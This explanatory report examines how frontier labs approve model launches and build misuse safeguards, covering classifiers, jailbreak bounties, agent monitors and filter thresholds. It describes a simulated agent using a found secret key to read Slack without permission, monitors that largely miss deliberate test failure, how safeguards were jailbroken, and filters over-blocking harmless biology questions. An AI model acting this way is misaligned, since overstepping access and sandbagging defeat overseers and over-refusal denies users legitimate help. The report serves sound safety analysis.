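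Even when the approval chain is well documented, it can be unclear who made a particular decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but "OpenAI" could mean the chief executive, the committee or both.

### Anthropic's chain of decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve each Risk Report and any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also approves individual deployment decisions, reviews major contracts and settles questions about what the policy means.

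If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve, either can block a release by refusing. The officer's power to refuse is probably the clearest veto held by an employee at either company, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no comparable power. But the rules for approving a Risk Report contain no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs. An officer who is willing to resign over a launch has far more influence than one who is not. The officer also receives reports that Anthropic may have broken its policy, which creates a conflict of interest if the complaint is about something the officer approved. Anthropic expanded the ways for employees to report such problems in February 2026.

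Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. After the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report, they send both bodies the report, their decision and the feedback from staff. The board and the trust can then oversee the decision, but the policy does not require the company to wait for them. The board can also put pressure on the chief executive or replace him, as any company's board can, but replacing him would be a drastic way to stop one launch.

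An exception applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what its competitors are doing. For example, Anthropic might think that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but argue that a new model would add little risk because rival models can already do the same things. This is called a marginal risk argument. If it plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes. Either body can therefore block the decision in the cases where competition is most likely to weaken the company's standards. However, the clause does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer do, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

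OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The framework does not require the board's approval.

Timing also limits what Anthropic's board can do. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so a model can launch between reports. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, but the steps for informing the board and the trust apply to Risk Reports. The trust may still hear about a launch earlier, because an April 2026 update requires Anthropic to brief it regularly. The update also lets the trust order an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the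 choice of reviewer.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and unclear authority

Google DeepMind's approval chain is harder to describe. In early 2025 its framework named several councils that could review the company's response to a dangerous capability, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of its leadership, and it recommended appointing an executive risk officer.

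Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of their most capable models, which gave Microsoft a formal role in OpenAI's launches. Neither the decision-making rules in OpenAI's 2025 framework nor its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions this board, so it may no longer exist or have a say in releases.

Unclear authority is a wider problem. The Future of Life Institute found that the fuller frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, "sometimes lack" clear decision authority. It criticized xAI most harshly, because it found no procedure there connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Among the three leading companies, the problem is worst at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both say who decides, but they say less about when their boards must step in.

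METR found in March 2025 that ten of twelve company policies included some form of accountability. But it counted intentions to set up oversight, which could mean anything from a board that can cancel a launch to one that only receives an annual briefing. The count therefore doesn't show who has to agree to a release.

| | Advises | Can block | Decides | Oversees or overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
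| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts, if OpenAI asks them | Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee; the board, which can reverse decisions |
| Anthropic | Staff who draft and criticise the Risk Report; outside reviewers | Chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, by refusing approval; the board and the trust, if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board and the trust, usually after the decision; the trust can order an outside review |
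| Google DeepMind | Review councils | Unclear whether any body can do so independently of executives | Unclear | Unclear |

### A disagreement over a filter

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model capable enough in biology to need safeguards. Its engineers agreed beforehand that the biology filter must catch at least 95% of dangerous test requests. The filter catches 97% on its strict setting and 91% on its loose setting, which interrupts far fewer scientists.

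The product manager wants to launch on Tuesday with the filter on its loose setting and tighten it later, because two large laboratories have threatened to cancel their contracts. The safety lead wants the strict setting. The company's lawyer has discovered that a salesperson promised both laboratories unrestricted answers about biology, and wants two weeks to renegotiate before anyone switches on the strict setting.

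Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group would consider whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It would probably find the loose setting inadequate, because that setting misses the target the engineers chose in advance. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so the group might suggest launching with the strict setting and dealing with the two laboratories separately, rather than holding back the whole model.

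The lawyer's problem is real, but it doesn't affect whether the filter is safe. If the strict setting is good enough, the chief executive has an ordinary business decision to make about whether to launch on Tuesday and risk a contract dispute or wait two weeks and avoid it.

Suppose the chief executive sides with the product manager. The Safety Advisory Group cannot stop the launch, but the framework requires adequate safeguards, so the chief executive would have to conclude that a filter catching 91% is enough after all. The Safety and Security Committee can stop it, under the terms agreed with California. The committee is not allowed to consider the lost contracts, so it would have to disregard the product manager's best argument. But it can act only if it learns of the dispute before Tuesday.

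At Anthropic, the safety lead would need to persuade only the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could refuse to approve the loose filter setting. The product manager might reply that a rival's model already answers the same questions. If that argument played a major role in the Risk Report's case for going ahead, the board and the trust would also have to agree, raising the number of approvals needed from two to four.

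Under both companies' rules, the safety lead and the product manager can only advise. The lawyer has no vote on the launch either, but few chief executives would go ahead if the lawyer told them it was illegal.

### Outside testers

Companies also let outsiders examine their models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for dangerous abilities. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deception and other signs that a model is pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Government testing can carry legal weight in some countries, but under the companies' own frameworks outside testers can only advise.

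The company also controls much of what outside testers can do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI works with them if it judges that a launch needs deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group then considers their findings along with other evidence. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser, saying only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. A tester who gets a few days with a model can report what they found, but can't rule out that longer testing would have found more.

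Anthropic gives the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports more freedom, letting them publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. But their reviews can arrive too late to affect a launch. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. If everyone uses the full time, the public sees the reviews about five weeks after the board receives the report, when customers may already be using the model. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

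Embedded evaluators are a newer idea, meant to give outsiders a longer and closer look. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic had begun working with them by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

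This kind of access could reveal problems that tests of a finished model would miss. An evaluator who could inspect Anthropic's internal systems might have noticed much sooner that contractors were using its models without biology filters. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. However, bank supervisors work for authorities that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while the evaluators Amodei describes would verify, report and assess. An embedded evaluator who found a serious problem the day before a launch could warn Anthropic and report it, but the company would still decide whether to launch.

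## How do the safeguards work, and what do they cost to run?

The people who approve a launch are judging layers of safeguards: filters, monitors and the model's training. The extra computing these require varies widely. One of Anthropic's filters adds perhaps 1% to the computing a model needs, while the monitors on OpenAI's own research runs add about 20%.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a model why the virus samples in a laboratory experiment keep dying. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone trying to build a weapon. The process described here for handling such a question combines parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems.

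The system first checks the account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company can make Astra refuse more dual-use requests from accounts it considers risky, and vetted biology organisations can get more help than the public.

A misuse classifier then checks the question. It can block an openly dangerous request before the model generates any text, but this question is ambiguous, and in this example the classifier lets it through.

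The model itself then responds, and its training might lead it to refuse, or to explain in general terms how laboratories store samples without troubleshooting this experiment. OpenAI trains the model's responses to biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. If each misses one dangerous request in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when they always miss the same requests.

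While the model writes, another classifier checks the answer. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it produces each word. If they suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text and uses a separate check to decide whether to block the answer or let it continue.

When a check confirms a problem, the company can block the answer or send the request to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists the topics that trigger its new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's answers about frontier AI development without telling the user. It dropped the plan the day after launch, following an outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s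 Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Hiding a downgrade makes it harder for attackers to learn what the filter detects, but it also keeps honest users from knowing whether their answers have been weakened.

The last layer works after the conversation. Someone building a weapon would probably need help with many steps, so OpenAI worries less about one bad answer than about a series of them. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review, and OpenAI can restrict or ban them. Businesses that build apps on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Reviewing accounts this way requires keeping some record of what people asked.

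| Layer | What it catches that other layers may miss | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | A known bad actor asking an ordinary-looking question | A new account, or a stolen one with a good record |
| Classifier on the request | An openly dangerous request, before the model answers | A harmless-looking question with a dangerous answer |
| The model's own training | Harmful requests outside the classifiers' few topics | A jailbreak aimed at the model |
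| Classifier on the answer | Dangerous text, whatever question led to it | Text that looks harmless out of context |
| Later analysis | A harmful project spread over many conversations | Harm that happens before anyone spots the pattern |

### Building a misuse classifier

Anthropic's method, published in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. (Anthropic uses the same word for the document that describes how Claude should behave.) In the paper's chemistry example, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden list includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The classifier learns from the allowed list which harmless requests resemble dangerous ones.

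The developers then turn the list into a working filter:

1. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. The category determines whether each example counts as harmful.
2. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise content rather than particular words.
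3. Another model invents new attacks, which become further examples.
4. The developers train a small language model on all of this, together with a large pool of ordinary requests that it should leave alone.
5. People try to break the result, and the developers use what they find to improve it.

Classifying the answer is harder because the classifier must judge text that the model hasn't finished. At each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. During training, the developers compare the estimate at every token with the label on the whole answer, so that the classifier learns to detect harmful answers early.

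The main advantage of starting from a written list is that the company can change the rules and generate new training data to match. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology filter in the summer of 2026. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

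### The first Constitutional Classifiers

To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success showed that a safeguard can fail even when its classifier works, because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending text for a short while after the classifier had flagged it.

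This early version also refused too many harmless requests. The team then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the early version, so the study did not show that a single filter could be as hard to break as the early version and as unobtrusive as the later one.

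In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set out to reduce both costs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but they began with a stronger filter that cost about 50% more to run. The older output classifier read answers without the questions, and some dangerous answers look innocent that way, so they introduced an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is less than half the rate, but the difference could easily be luck, because at the older rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 queries.

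### Checking in two stages

A cheap first check can remove most of that cost. Suppose a full classifier uses 25% as much computing as the model it guards. Running it on everything adds 25% to the cost of every request. Now put a check in front that costs 1% and passes only the most suspicious 5% of traffic to the full classifier. The average added cost is

1% + (5% × 25%) = 2.25%,

which is about one-eleventh as much.

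False alarms from the first check do little harm, because they only trigger a second look. But a dangerous request that the first check misses never reaches the full classifier. If the first check forwards 98% of dangerous requests and the full classifier catches 95% of those, together they catch about 93%. It therefore makes sense to set the first check to forward even mildly suspicious requests. Even if it forwarded 20% of traffic, the added cost would be only 6%.

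In Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second to run on the same traffic, but it ran on everything, so it accounted for roughly 77% of the total cost. To save much more, the team had to make the first stage cheaper.

They did this with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's own activations. For each token, it calculates

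*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights that says how much each activation counts, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *a* in order to write its answer, so the probe adds only one weighted sum. In training, the team averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't set off the alarm.

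In the final system, a probe screens everything, and a second probe and a separate classifier jointly judge what it flags.

| System | Computing cost | Refusals or flags on real traffic | Result of human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 2025 | Not reported | High | Nobody answered all ten questions, even at half detail |
| Practical version, 2025 | 23.7% of the model's | 0.38 points more refusals | Automated tests only |
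| Exchange classifier, 2026 | About 50% more than the older design | Not reported | One attack answered all eight questions at half detail or better, after 100 hours of work |
| Two stages, 2026 | 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier | Not reported | None matched an unguarded model on all eight questions in the bounty programme; experts outside it found universal jailbreaks |
| Two stages with probes, 2026 | Over 40 times less than the exchange classifier | 0.05% flagged | None matched an unguarded model on all eight questions in over 1,700 hours |

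The final system's overhead is roughly 1%, based on combined figures from two studies whose safeguards protected different models. It would flag about 500 in a million requests, whereas the practical 2025 version would have caused about 3,800 extra refusals. This is strong evidence that filters against weapons of mass destruction can add little overhead and rarely disrupt ordinary users.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Experts with automated tools jailbroke the earlier two-stage system after bounty hunters had failed to, so a test that finds no jailbreak may partly reflect who did the testing. The tests also covered only weapons questions. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because so much of it is dual-use. Anthropic claims only that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

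### Partial answers instead of refusals

Developers run classifiers alongside the model, but they also try to make the model's own answers safer. A model that can only comply or refuse has to infer the user's intent, and if it misjudges an attacker, it may answer a harmful request in full. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which bases training on the safety of the answer instead of the intent behind the question.

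Suppose someone asks how much of a pesticide makes the air in a closed room dangerous. Under the older approach, the model might refuse, which doesn't help a worried gardener, or give an exact figure, which could help a poisoner. A safe completion could explain the symptoms of exposure, how to ventilate the room and whom to call, while leaving out the dose. Training rewards the model for helping, either directly or by suggesting a safer alternative, and penalizes unsafe content in proportion to the harm it could do.

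OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe. Other researchers keep the refusal but make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a refusing model towards an explanation and a constructive alternative.

Newer models still involve a trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals on the hardest topics. OpenAI found that Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use biology requests, up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, saw the same pattern when it tested the models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but let through 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

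### Monitors that can stop an agent

Filters and safe completions deal mainly with what users ask for, so they offer little protection when an agent (a model carrying out a long task) does more than a harmless request allows. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

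OpenAI's misalignment monitor looks for behaviour like this. It reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its written reasoning (chain of thought). If it detects a severe problem, such as deleting data that the user never mentioned, it can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. For developers whose programs call the model through the API, the task simply stops.

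The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may finish a harmful action before the monitor intervenes. Codex also has a stricter check called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands before they run. Auto-review protects better against irreversible actions, but the agent has to wait for each verdict.

Coverage also varies by product. Some API requests contain nothing that links them to earlier steps in the same task, so the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the task automatically. OpenAI doesn't monitor one older interface this way because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

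The monitors are much better at detecting break-ins than deliberate failure. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor with access to everything except hidden reasoning caught every successful attack.

Hidden reasoning here means anything a model works out without writing it down, and Astra can do far more of it than its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems whose difficulty the institute rated at about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

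In another test, OpenAI told Astra to fail a multiple-choice exam on dangerous knowledge, and the first stage of OpenAI's production monitor flagged almost none of the deliberate errors. Deliberately wrong answers look like honest mistakes and lack the series of suspicious actions that would reveal an attack. So these monitors offer little protection against a model deliberately failing the capability tests that determine which safeguards it needs.

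### The bill in computing, staff and time

Monitoring agents costs much more than filtering chats. In its own training and testing, OpenAI runs small classifiers on every token and sends anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, a company spending $500 million on computing for such work would pay about $100 million more to monitor it.

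Red-teaming takes computing too. In one measured part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards, running Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip, here measured in units of Nvidia's older A100). At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, a small sum for a frontier developer, but the figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models. The attacks found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with hacking, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private firms also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

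Skilled staff may be harder to find than computing power. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This took them away from whatever they would otherwise have built. Both companies have also committed staff to handling jailbreak reports around the clock after launch.

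Stronger safeguards can also delay research. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

### Why late safeguards set the launch date

A launch has to wait until the model, the product and the safeguards are all ready, so whichever is finished last sets the date. Suppose a company will finish its model in week 10 and its product in week 12, and needs eight weeks to build and test the safeguards. If it starts on the safeguards in week 2, they are ready in week 10 and it can launch in week 12. If it starts in week 10, the launch slips to week 18. Only faster work on the safeguards would then bring the launch forward.

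Starting early is difficult because the company may not yet know what it needs to guard against. Less than four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model might have Critical hacking ability. Some of the work also has to wait for the model. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each one. Red-teamers need the complete system to attack, and if they find a serious weakness, engineers may have to retrain a classifier and test it again. Extra staff can speed up parts of this cycle, but engineers still have to finish each fix before anyone can test it.

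A company can launch a model sooner by accepting a less precise filter. After researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic had an improved classifier ready within three weeks of the original launch. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched with almost all of biology blocked. It estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The improved version arrived 59 days after the launch.

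Companies can also save time by reusing safeguards from earlier models. A constitution and its training examples remain useful when the model changes, even if the probes don't. OpenAI built Astra's protections on those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but strengthening them still delayed Astra's release.

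## How strict should a misuse filter be?

A company that launches with an imprecise filter still has to decide how strict to make it by setting a threshold, the estimated chance of harm above which the filter blocks a request. The filter can block a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a blood test (a false positive), or let a harmful one through (a missed danger). Lowering the threshold reduces missed dangers but increases false positives.

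### A rule for setting the threshold

Suppose a request is dangerous with probability *p*. Letting a dangerous request through costs *H*, and blocking a harmless one costs *C*. If the filter lets the request through, the expected cost is *pH*. If it blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, because blocking does damage only when the request was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

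*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If wrongly blocking a request wastes $2 of somebody's time and missing a dangerous one costs $20,000, a company should block any request with more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous. Almost every request near that threshold is harmless, so a large number of false positives does not by itself show that the company set its threshold badly.

In a hypothetical month, a company receives 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Filter A catches 90% of the dangerous requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Filter B catches 99% and flags 2%. The last two columns give the total cost of both kinds of mistake when *C* is $2.

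| Policy | Dangers missed | Harmless requests blocked | Cost if *H* is $20,000 | Cost if *H* is $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | $2 million | $200 million |
| Filter A | 10 | About 10,000 | $220,000 | $20.02 million |
| Filter B | 1 | About 200,000 | $420,000 | $2.4 million |
| Block all biology | 0 | About 10 million | $20 million | $20 million |

Filter B catches nine more dangerous requests than Filter A but blocks about 190,000 more harmless ones, or about 21,000 for each extra catch. Filter B is the better choice if missing a dangerous request costs more than about 21,000 times as much as blocking a harmless one. At $2 per harmless request blocked, that threshold is about $42,000. If missing a dangerous request costs $2 million, a company that has only Filter A would do just as well by blocking all biology requests.

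A fallback lowers *C*. Anthropic argued at Fable 5's launch that an answer from its weaker model was "a far better experience than an outright refusal". If the weaker answer costs the user 50 cents instead of $2, Filter B becomes worthwhile once a missed danger costs about $10,600. A company with a decent fallback can therefore justify a stricter filter.

### A looser filter or a better one

Filters A and B could be the same classifier set at different thresholds. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. A classifier that caught 99% of dangerous requests and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones would miss one dangerous request and block about 10,000 harmless ones. It would be better than Filters A and B whatever the values of *H* and *C*.

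A company can also reduce blocking by narrowing what it counts as dangerous. If it decides that users may look for flaws in software, the filter will interrupt fewer programmers even though it is no better at distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones. Users see fewer blocks whether the company improved the filter or relaxed its rules. An outsider would need both error rates (safe requests blocked and dangerous requests allowed) from before and after the change, measured against the same definition of danger, to know which it did.

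### Why the rule is hard to apply

Nobody knows *H*, the cost of missing a dangerous request. Most missed requests lead nowhere, so *H* is the chance that one contributes to a disaster, multiplied by the damage. For a $20 billion disaster, a chance of 1 in a million gives $20,000, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 gives $2 million. These are the two values in the table, and they favour different filters. A company cannot run an experiment to find out which is closer to the truth.

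The rule also treats each request separately, but attackers can try again. Someone who gets past Filter B 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Against Filter A, they would have about the same chance after ten attempts. Filter B is stricter, so an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which helps most if the company uses the extra time to notice the account.

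Anthropic charges for biology requests that its filter blocks before the model has answered, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Honest users whose requests are blocked also pay the charge. At Fable 5's launch price, a blocked question of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent, so the charge could only deter someone making attempts in bulk.

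Finally, *H* should include only the harm that the attacker could not have done anyway. Anthropic applies this principle in cybersecurity by trying to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It is less strict about flaws they can find. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new. This reasoning implies that a company should loosen its filter as other tools catch up, but it also gives every company a reason to loosen its filter by pointing to the others.

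### Fable 5's safety margin in cybersecurity

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four classes of request. At the June launch it handled them as follows.

| Class | Examples | What Anthropic wanted the filter to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Authorised break-in tests; writing code that exploits a flaw; finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
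| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

The blocks in the third row are deliberate and make up most of what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected the change to frustrate users.

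The margin also helps when someone gets past the filter, because an attacker who gets only slightly past it reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic put the jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category, including the one that led it to add another classifier that month. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure is the share of sessions, across all users, in which any safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly. A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief US mistook it for a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter flags. The average can be low even if the filter makes the model almost useless to one profession. If 4% of sessions involved biology and the filter blocked every one of them, the overall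 figure would still be only 4%. The specialist's own team found that legitimate security prompts triggered the fallback much more often than 5% of the time, and that even routine terms such as "CVE", the label for an entry in a public list of known software flaws, frequently triggered it.

### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company blocked much more with Fable 5 because it was worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and that its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. That virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill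 could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

These worries all raise *H*. Biology also makes *p* hard to estimate, because dangerous work and valuable work can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic faced a high *H* and had a filter that could not yet tell dangerous work from valuable work, so it was close to the situation in the table where blocking the whole subject makes sense.

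The filter blocked many questions that no expert would consider dangerous. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June 2026, tested the model on 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

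With so few questions per subject, chance could explain why the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. But a filter that let through even half of school biology questions would almost never block 15 in a row. The test contained no dangerous requests, so it measures how often the filter interrupted students, not how many attackers it stopped. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

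On August 7 Anthropic switched to the retrained filter that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

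The 85% also roughly measures how much of the original blocking was unnecessary. If people kept asking the same mix of questions, two months later Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer at least 85 of every 100 requests the old filter had blocked.

Anthropic credits the improvement to a classifier that got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. The company also moved the boundary, which reduced the safety margin. It checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement did not give the share of dangerous requests that either version caught. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 85% came from a better filter and how much from a looser one.

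### Was the alternative a delay?

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have taken weeks or months, which is consistent with the new filter arriving 59 days after launch. The delay might have been shorter than that, because a government order took Fable 5 offline from June 12 to July 1, and dealing with it may have slowed the biology work. It might also have been longer, because a team working before launch would have had fewer real conversations to learn from, and Anthropic keeps these partly to identify false positives.

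For most people with biology questions, launching Fable 5 with those questions blocked was no worse than delaying the launch. Opus 4.8 would have answered their questions either way, and under the plan Anthropic chose, they could use Fable 5 for everything else. The exception was anyone whose software did not switch models automatically. In the outside test, blocked questions returned errors, and such errors can halt a longer automated job.

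But Anthropic had other options besides delay. In April it had judged that Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, had probably crossed its threshold for known weapons. It could have started then on a filter that could recognise a school biology question. In the month before launch it did move staff onto safeguards, but for cybersecurity. Anthropic's claim is therefore convincing about the choice it faced in June, when the precise filter did not exist, but less so about April, when it still had two months to build one.

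### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, kept the August biology filter but loosened the cybersecurity one. Users could now ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Anthropic still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the version that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software, whereas attackers often have only the compiled version, so the change helps defenders more.

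Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from the new permission, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, but the filter also seems to have improved. On a sample of purely defensive work, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer tasks than Fable 5. It also flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test set, and held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model per task. This is better evidence than Anthropic gave for the biology filter, because it covers both blocking harmless work and missing harmful work. Its main weakness is that Anthropic designed the tests and had an AI model decide which work was defensive.

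Meanwhile, *H* was rising. With its safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test using the Firefox browser, up from 221 for the model behind Fable 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of this greater hacking ability. Fable 5.1 still had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

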